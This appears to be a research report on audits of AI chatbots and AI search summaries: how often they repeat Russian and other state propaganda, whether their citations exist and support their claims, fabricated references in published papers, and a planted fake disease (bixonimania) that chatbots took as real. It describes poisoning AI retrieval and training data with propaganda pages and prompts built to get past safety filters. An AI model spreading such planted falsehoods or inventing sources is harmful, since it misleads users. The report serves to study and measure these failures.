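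The choice of claims matters as much. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, got very different results from two sets of questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, ranging from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID. Some answers were out of date, but no model repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive topics. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors in chatbots' answers about fake images and false claims then circulating online. For example, ChatGPT and two Gemini models accepted a fake picture of the Earth seen from a moon crater as genuine. Many of these questions were about pictures and videos, which a chatbot may misjudge for reasons unrelated to its sources.

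Fifteen claims are also a small sample, however many answers they produce, because chatbots tend to fail on the same ones. If an audit collects $n$ answers, $m$ for each claim, and answers about the same claim have a correlation of $\rho$, the audit is about as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. NewsGuard collected 30 answers per claim. If $\rho$ is 0.3, a value picked here only for illustration, its 450 answers are worth about 46 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 4 percentage points to 14. Another 15 claims from the same network could then easily have given a rate of 25% or 40%.

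### What counts as a failure

In July 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on state propaganda. One false claim was that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI described the story in detail and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

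Auditors could classify this answer in several ways. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* checked whether each answer began accurately or challenged the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria was classed as a debunk, one that met none as a complete fail, and any other as muddled. NewsGuard's 2025 audit counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with no more than a caveat urging caution. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, recorded only whether an answer confirmed the claim.

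| Answer | NewsGuard | NPR | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim as fact | Misinformation | Complete fail | Supports the claim |
| Repeats the claim, then urges caution | Misinformation | Muddled, if any part is accurate | Supports the claim only if it confirms it |
| Declines to answer | Non-response | Complete fail, as the rule is worded | Does not support the claim |
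| Rejects the claim from the start | Debunk | Debunk | Does not support the claim |

Comparisons over time depend heavily on how refusals are counted. According to The Decoder, the share of false answers in NewsGuard's monthly audit rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that developers had made their chatbots answer more questions and given them web access. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, so the disappearance of refusals accounts for about half of the overall increase. Debunks also rose, from about 51% to 65% of all responses.

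Broader definitions of failure produce higher failure rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by the company Forum AI, in which 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

Some audits assess the sources an assistant uses instead of the claims it makes. The American think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). But the think tank's memo, FDD (2026), treats the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera as a problematic source, and an answer that cites Al Jazeera may be accurate.

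### LLM grooming or data voids?

NewsGuard presented its 33% figure as the result of LLM grooming. Alyukov and colleagues disagreed, attributing most citations of the Pravda network to data voids, which are topics with so few reliable sources that poor ones dominate the search results.

One piece of evidence for grooming is the network's tiny human audience. NewsGuard reported that one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month, although the network was publishing millions of articles a year. The French agency VIGINUM found that the network deliberately optimised its pages for search engines. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, the pro-Kremlin propagandist John Mark Dougan said that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

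Assistants might also find the network's pages through links on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found such links in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that users of X attach to misleading posts. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to false stories on the network's sites.

This evidence makes the network's intention plausible but doesn't prove it. Dougan's remark describes a strategy, and he had reasons to exaggerate. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI companies data for blocking false claims.

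The case for data voids depends on which questions bring up the network's pages. On 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, five were closely matched to obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three were about broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked.

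Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Links to the network's sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Copilot. Only four of these used such a link to support a false claim. Most of the others treated the claim as unverified or connected it with disinformation, but about a third presented the network's version as one side of conflicting reports.

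All 34 links came in reply to the NewsGuard prompts and the obscure prompts, and none in reply to the three broad ones. One would expect this pattern if assistants cite the network only when they find little else. Alyukov and colleagues add that the network reposts pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. They argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics.

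However, 13 prompts are very few. Copilot answered each prompt eight times, nearly always in the same way, so about four prompts could account for all the links. If four of the 13 prompts had produced links purely by chance, the probability that none of the three broad prompts was among them would be

$$\frac{10 \cdot 9 \cdot 8 \cdot 7}{13 \cdot 12 \cdot 11 \cdot 10} \approx 0.29.$$

This calculation is rough, and the researchers' own regression did find a statistically significant association between the obscure prompts and links to the network. They call their study preliminary and do not rule out other explanations.

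Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The first two criticisms seem fair, although NewsGuard described its three kinds of prompt and its scoring categories. The third is only partly right. Under NewsGuard's stated rule, an answer that identified the claim as misinformation counted as a debunk, but a heavily hedged answer could count as misinformation.

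Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 33% and 5%. Assuming the same illustrative correlation of 0.3, the true rate in the smaller study would be unlikely to exceed about 12%, still below the lower end of NewsGuard's range. The malign prompts, the stricter coding rule and the different chatbots are more likely causes. The audits also took place at different times, and publicity about the first may have led developers to make changes before the second.

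### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The two explanations overlap. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), who led NewsGuard's audit, agrees that chatbots do well on heavily covered events and badly on obscure ones, and argues that propagandists exploit the gaps in coverage. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian attack on a Ukrainian city. No such instructor existed. Inventing him created a data void, because no earlier news report could contradict the story, and several chatbots repeated it.

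For the same reason, checking whether the network appears across all kinds of questions is a weak test of grooming. Even a successful campaign would have the most effect on questions that few other pages cover.

A better test would vary the network's pages and the credible pages separately. Let $r(n, c)$ be the rate of false answers, where $n$ is 1 if the assistant can find the network's pages and 0 if it can't, and $c$ is the same for credible pages on the claim. Where credible pages are missing, the network's effect is

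$$r(1,0) - r(0,0),$$

and, with the network present, the effect of missing credible pages is

$$r(1,0) - r(1,1).$$

Both differences can be large. If $r(1,0)$ is 40% and the other two rates are 5%, either removing the network's pages or adding credible ones would prevent most of the errors. But if $r(0,0)$ is instead 35%, because other pro-Kremlin sites carry the same claim, the network adds only 5 percentage points to the error rate.

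NewsGuard's May 2025 audit provides some evidence for the second case. Some chatbots no longer cited the Pravda network but still repeated Russian false claims, citing other propaganda sites instead. Sadeghi takes this as a sign that the claims have saturated the web. The finding also suggests that the network may matter less than the sources it copies.

Researchers could run the full test with a search tool whose results they control. They would also have to run it with web search off to find out whether the network has influenced a model through training. Neither experiment would establish what the network's owners intend, though internal documents like the leaked plans of the Social Design Agency could.

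A July 2026 study by the British think tank Demos looked at the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an outlet that presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and both the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and tested five models on them in English, German and French.

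In *AI Manipulation*, Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, puts the total at 3,000 answers. In 16.6% of them, the model endorsed the outlet's material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the claim in some way. The failure rate is 16.6%, or 47.5% if answers that didn't reveal the sanctions also count as failures.

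According to Nilsson-Julien, Demos attributes the outlet's visibility to many small technical details that make its site look legitimate to AI systems. Using such details is closer to deliberate manipulation than bulk reposting is, although the claims were so lurid that few reliable outlets probably covered them. The study is also weaker evidence about ordinary users than its headline suggests. OpenAI objected that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product.

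### Chatbots, search engines and AI summaries

A chatbot's failure rate means little unless it is compared with that of a search engine, which people would probably use instead. NPR and NewsGuard compared the two. Their test used 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, all first spread between December 2025 and July 2026, with one neutral and one leading question about each. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

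On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge a claim. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

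The rule was generous to search engines because one good link on the page was enough, even if a reader might never click it. But the four search engines included Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their average failure rate. The summaries are also hard to compare. Google showed one for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing showed one for fewer than half, so each company's rate covers a different set of questions.

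Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The first objection is about the coding rule and is only partly convincing, because a warning in the sixth paragraph, as in the Meta AI answer, is useful only to someone who reads that far. The second objection is correct but limited, because the test estimates how often an assistant fails when someone asks about fresh propaganda and does not measure how often people ask.

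Chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at largely similar rates. Claude cited such sites more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled it, or it may have found little else about those claims.

### Whether fact-checks change the answers

If data voids cause false answers, filling them with reliable sources should reduce the errors. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. This result is consistent with both sides of the grooming dispute, since propagandists can add questionable sources and journalists can add reliable ones.

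Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve models' answers. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* gives figures for such an effect, based on 2,268 answers by four models to questions about 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers, repeated it in 3%, and left it unclear whether it was true in the remaining 16%. An audit that counted only repeated falsehoods would miss this last group.

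The models rejected fabrications 93% of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked them, and 76% of the time otherwise. The fact-checks may not explain all of this difference, because fact-checkers don't choose claims at random. They may prefer claims that are widely known or easy to disprove, which other journalists are likely to cover too. The models' wording is stronger evidence that published corrections influenced their answers, because it echoed the vocabulary of corrections that had appeared before the model's training data ended. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory.

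Some evidence suggests that labelling a claim as false is not enough. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026) reports on experiments in which models absorbed false statements from training text despite repeated written warnings that they were untrue. A fact-check may work better because it also gives the true account, as the health department's correction does for Harrow Falls, but this explanation still needs testing.

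Adding fact-checks to a model's prompt can also help it judge claims. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given each claim. They did poorly on their own but better when given selected evidence from fact-checks.

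Full Fact's August 2026 analysis came closest to testing this on live products, because Full Fact asked the same questions before and after publishing its fact-checks. The analysis lists far fewer errors after publication, but two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, and Grok still treated an AI-generated video of a protest as real. The improvement may also have other causes, such as news coverage or changes to the models. Fact-checkers could isolate the effect of their work by choosing at random which of several equally important claims to publish fact-checks on first, then asking chatbots about all of them.

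## Audits of the citations that assistants give

Auditors can check an answer's citations without knowing beforehand which claims are false. They can test whether each reference exists, whether its link works, whether the page is relevant, whether it supports the claim and whether the answer is balanced. Readers can infer little about the result of one test from the percentage reported for another.

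### References that do not exist

Models invent references most often when they answer without retrieval. According to the University of Washington, researchers there and at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) found that GPT-4o fabricated 78–90% of its research citations. The same team built OpenScholar, an open assistant that retrieves passages from 45 million scientific papers and cites them. OpenScholar, which the team described in *Nature* in February 2026, cited sources as accurately as human experts did.

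Sixteen scientists also compared the assistants' answers with answers written by experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time, rising to 70% when GPT-4o ran inside OpenScholar's pipeline, but preferred the answer from GPT-4o alone only 32% of the time. Length may partly explain the preference for OpenScholar. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that answers from the two OpenScholar versions averaged 706 and 1,447 words, against 424 for the experts, and that the researchers attribute the preference to the answers' greater breadth and depth. The researchers caution that such systems cannot fully automate literature reviews, according to Nature Asia (2026).

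GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its fabrication rate is weak evidence about current assistants. The best recent figure is from CiteAudit, which found rates of 11% to 57% across commercial models, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). There seems to be no published rate for the models released in late 2026.

### Links that do not work

A dead link may point to a page that once existed or to one that never did. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to tell these cases apart. They counted a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy of the page from any date, and as hallucinated if it had none.

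One audit tested ten models and agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on research questions. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% had probably never worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent had the highest rate on both measures and gave the most links, 113 per question.

The two deep research agents together hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that used ordinary search. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent hallucinated only 3.5% of its own, less than the average for ordinary search. The difference may therefore be due to one product rather than to deep research in general.

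In a second test, three newer models answered questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of the links that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave, 9.4% were dead, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's rate was 17.4% for questions on healthcare and medicine.

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved would count as hallucinated and inflate the rates. An assistant can also give a wrong address for a real paper, so the rates do not measure how often assistants invent references.

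### Pages that do not support the claim

In May 2026 Onweller and colleagues published an audit of 14 models. They gave the models research questions that required web search, then extracted each claim and its citation from the reports. A program tested each link, and a language model judged separately whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows results for five of the models.

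| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The researchers call the last measure "factual accuracy", but it only compares the claim with the cited page, as does the criterion of that name in Anthropic's rubric. A reader who only clicks the links would find almost nothing wrong, because the pages open and are usually on the right subject.

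When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited sources supported fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine.

Their method may exaggerate the problem. Their program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the citation belongs only to the last one. It also checks each source separately. For example, a sentence about Harrow Falls might say that lead fell by 11%, and by nearly as much in towns with old pipes, and cite both the 2018 correction and the 2019 study. If each source supports only half of the sentence, both citations could fail. Longer reports may contain more sentences of this kind.

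*DeepTRACE*, which tested its assistants in August 2025, separates a wrong citation from a claim that has no support at all. Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $F_{ij}$ be 1 if source $j$ supports statement $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum F_{ij}}.$$

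Accuracy is the share of an answer's citations that are correct, and thoroughness is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes. A statement counts as unsupported only if none of the listed sources supports it. If an answer cited the 2019 study of neighbouring towns for the 11% fall in Harrow Falls and also listed the 2018 correction, which supports the figure, the citation would be wrong but the statement would count as supported.

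The paper gives citation accuracy as 40–80% across systems. GPT-5's deep research mode scored highest, at 79.1%, and only 12.5% of its relevant statements were unsupported. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31.4%, below the stated range. The paper gives two figures for Gemini's deep research agent, 40.3% in the text and 50.3% in the table.

Some of the results are hard to interpret. Perplexity's deep research agent had a citation accuracy of 58.0%, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements were unsupported. Most of its accurate citations may have accompanied statements that the grading model had classed as irrelevant to the question. The grading model's judgements of support also correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62).

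### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above its search results, reach far more people than deep research agents do. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery of Washington University in St. Louis sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They split these into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages the overview cited.

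The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. In most of these cases no cited page mentioned the claim, but for 2.7% of all claims a cited page contradicted it. The researchers did not read pages on social media and video sites. Even if those pages supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, about 5.3% of claims would remain unsupported. Some of these remaining claims were wrongly counted as unsupported, because weather pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

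A later study, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker support in overviews collected for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Of all statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

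This does not show that the overviews got worse between spring and autumn. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, and over a third of the overviews they received were about sport, while Agnoli and colleagues used long and often complex health questions. Agnoli and colleagues also used a different program to judge support, and corrected its results because it was stricter than human coders. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement only against the pages cited for it.

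A third test, by the AI company Oumi for the *New York Times*, scored whole answers from Google's AI Overviews instead of individual claims. Oumi reports that with Gemini 3, about 91% of the overviews it could assess answered a factual question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers that readers could not verify through the links rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Google said the study had "serious holes".

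Counting fully supported overviews gives a lower figure than counting supported claims, because one unsupported claim is enough for an overview to fail. If an overview makes $n$ claims, each supported with probability $p$ independently of the others, the chance that all of them are supported is $p^n$. With $p = 0.89$ and 13 claims, about the average in the study by Xu and colleagues, this is 22%. The actual figure in the study was 41.9%, because unsupported claims tended to occur together.

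| Audit | What it counted | Pages it compared with | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of a claim and a citation | The cited page | 39–77% for leading models |
| *DeepTRACE* | Citations | The cited page | 31–79% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claims | All pages the overview cited | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Statements with a citation | Pages cited for the statement | About 57% |
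| Oumi | Whole overviews | All pages the overview cited | 39%, counting only correct overviews |

Better-supported health overviews were not more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews for accuracy against criteria written by physicians, and found almost no correlation (0.01) between these scores and the share of supported statements. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. They suggest that the model that writes the overviews may answer from its training and then look for sources that fit, although their study cannot test this. In 22.2% of the cases where physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, the overview made such a claim.

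### One-sided answers

To test whether answers were balanced, *DeepTRACE* used 168 debate questions, many of which assumed one side was right, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. An answer counted as one-sided unless it included at least one statement for and one against.

By this rule, GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to 69.7% of the debate questions with ordinary search and 54.7% in its deep research mode. The deep research agents of You.com and Perplexity did so for 63.1%, Gemini's for 80.1% and Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode for 94.8%. These figures may partly reflect a tendency to go along with the user's assumption, and neutral questions might give lower rates.

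The rule is also crude because it measures only whether an answer mentions both sides, not whether it gives each the weight it deserves. A long report counts as balanced if it contains a single sentence of opposing evidence, however weak that evidence is. An answer to a question that the evidence has settled would count as one-sided if it correctly gave only one side.

### News

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is the largest audit of assistants' answers about news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about current affairs, and journalists judged the answers.

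The report by the EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers. The most common kind was a sourcing problem, found in 31% of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were each below 25%. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20% of answers (EBU, 2025).

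The 31% includes missing and misleading attributions as well as incorrect ones, so it is not a rate of false citations. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers and may attribute errors to them. But journalists are well placed to notice when an answer misrepresents their own reporting.

The answers showed signs of improvement. ASIS International reports that the BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers in February 2025, compared with 37% in the later round. The broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

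The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University provided an earlier baseline when it tested AI search tools in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the tools fabricated links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. A copy may fully support the claim, but it hides who did the reporting.

### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references end up in scientific papers, which assistants may later retrieve or learn from. Two audits published in 2026 tried to count the invented references, with very different results.

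Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how they looked up each reference's identifier and compared the title of the paper it belonged to with the title in the reference. If the titles differed, they searched four databases for the title in the reference. They counted the reference as fabricated only if none of them had that title.

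An analysis of 97.1 million references found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. (It gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406, apparently a misprint.)

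Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They searched for each title in large databases, then in Google Scholar if they had found no match. Some real references never match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models became common as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

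In August 2025 this excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Projecting the trend to the end of the year gives an estimated 146,932 non-existent references across the four collections for 2025. Zhao and colleagues consider this estimate conservative because they checked only titles.

### Why the two counts differ

The second audit's wider range of fields explains only part of the gap. PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz and colleagues used, accounts for nearly two thirds of the monthly total that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, Zhao and colleagues' excess of 0.27% for that archive is roughly 1,390 non-existent references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found about 51 such references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about 27.

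The most likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues left out references without PubMed identifiers, nearly a quarter of those in the papers they checked. An invented paper usually has no identifier, so the references they left out may contain most of the fakes. They also measured how many of their detections were correct (91%) but, as Practical Neurology notes, not how many fakes they missed, so their count is best read as a minimum.

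The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured could also include real references. If authors began to cite more reports, websites or very new papers that databases lack, the failure rate would rise even if no references were invented. The researchers tried to remove non-academic sources, but their estimate still depends on the baseline failure rate staying the same.

### How far AI is the cause

Neither audit can show how a particular reference came about. The possible causes that Topaz and colleagues list are careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell fraudulent or poor papers. These can overlap, since a paper mill can use a language model.

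The evidence is stronger for the overall rise. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose in all four collections, most steeply from mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues also found the sharpest increase in mid-2024. They point out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper, which would delay the effect of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That does not explain the delay on preprint servers, where papers appear much sooner. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later arrival of AI search and research agents may have contributed.

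They also estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts. Fields with more signs of AI writing had more non-existent references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. Inexperience could contribute to both, because the people who wrote such papers had published less than others in their field. Still, a sudden rise across so many fields is hard to explain without AI. The pattern of errors also fits careless use of AI better than mass fraud, because the increase was mostly in papers where only a small share of references failed to match.

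The audits do not show which assistants the authors used or whether web search was on. An author may also have copied an invented reference from an earlier paper. The counts therefore do not measure how often any current assistant invents references.

### From published papers back to assistants

Existing checks remove only some of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. In the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. Other articles had already cited some of the fabricated references. Fabricated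 references also appeared in systematic reviews, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines.

Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. An assistant that searches for an invented title may therefore find it listed and take the listing as evidence that the paper exists.

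## Case reports of errors that spread through AI answers

An audit can estimate how often assistants make a certain kind of error, but it rarely shows where an error came from. A case report traces one error from its origin to the answer, so it can show that such errors happen and sometimes how. It can't show how often they happen, because people write up the tests in which a planted falsehood reached the answer, and nobody counts the false pages that assistants didn't repeat.

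The dates in a case can help show whether an error came through training, retrieval or people copying it between documents.

### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turned the eyelids pink. She wanted to show her students how information travels from the web into a language model's answers. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on his report, the team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers released without peer review.

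| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the condition as real |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint |
| 27 November 2024 | A journal paper cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint |

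The preprints contained many signs that they were fake. The second one, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means "lying loser", and one of the funders is the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. The reported effect was larger in people with skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. Two papers in the reference list have "bixonimania" in their titles and are dated 2023, before the team introduced the word. According to Smithsonian magazine, at least one of the preprints stated that the entire paper was made up.

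However, most of these signs were not in the second preprint's abstract, which reads much like an ordinary trial's apart from the skin types and wavelengths. The made-up participants first appear in the description of the study design, and the joke funders appear at the end. An assistant that retrieved only the abstract, or a person who read only that far, would have missed both.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some of the questions contained the name, so a model could have generated a description from the name alone. Others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. Answers to these that named bixonimania are better evidence that the error had spread, because a model is very unlikely to produce the invented name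 by chance.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of screens.

She attributes the answers mainly to training. She says that developers build their models on Common Crawl, so whatever enters that archive can come out in an answer. This is unlikely for the answers of April 2024, because the first blog post was then less than seven weeks old and developers usually need months to train and release a model. Meta, for example, released Llama 3.1 405B about seven months after its training data ended. The second preprint can't have contributed to the April answers because it did not appear until May.

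Retrieval fits the dates much better, since a search engine can find a blog post within days. Osmanovic Thunström says she noticed "immediately" that chatbots had picked up the posts. She adds that they now take in information from the internet in real time.

It is harder to tell how the error reached later answers. Both magazines report that chatbots could still suggest bixonimania in 2025. By then, a new model could have learned about it in training, but the pages were also still online, so a chatbot could have found them through a web search. Asking the same models with web search turned off would help separate the two routes, but no such test seems to have been published.

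The invented condition also reached a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with more severe darkening spent more time looking at screens. Its discussion of possible causes described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of periorbital melanosis and cited the second preprint.

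*Quo Vadis?* (2026) states that researchers who relied on AI output helped to spread the fake disease. This may be true of the *Cureus* paper, but the published evidence doesn't establish it. Its reference to the preprint gives the real title and address, so the authors could have found the preprint through an ordinary search. However they found it, they probably did not read it closely.

The journal's *Retraction* notice (2026) identifies three irrelevant references in the paper, including one to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree with the retraction. For the 16 months before the retraction, an assistant could have retrieved a peer-reviewed paper that treated bixonimania as real. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to accept the condition, but she does not describe testing this. Her view fits the experiments in which research agents adopted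 false conclusions more often from documents written like research papers than from blogs.

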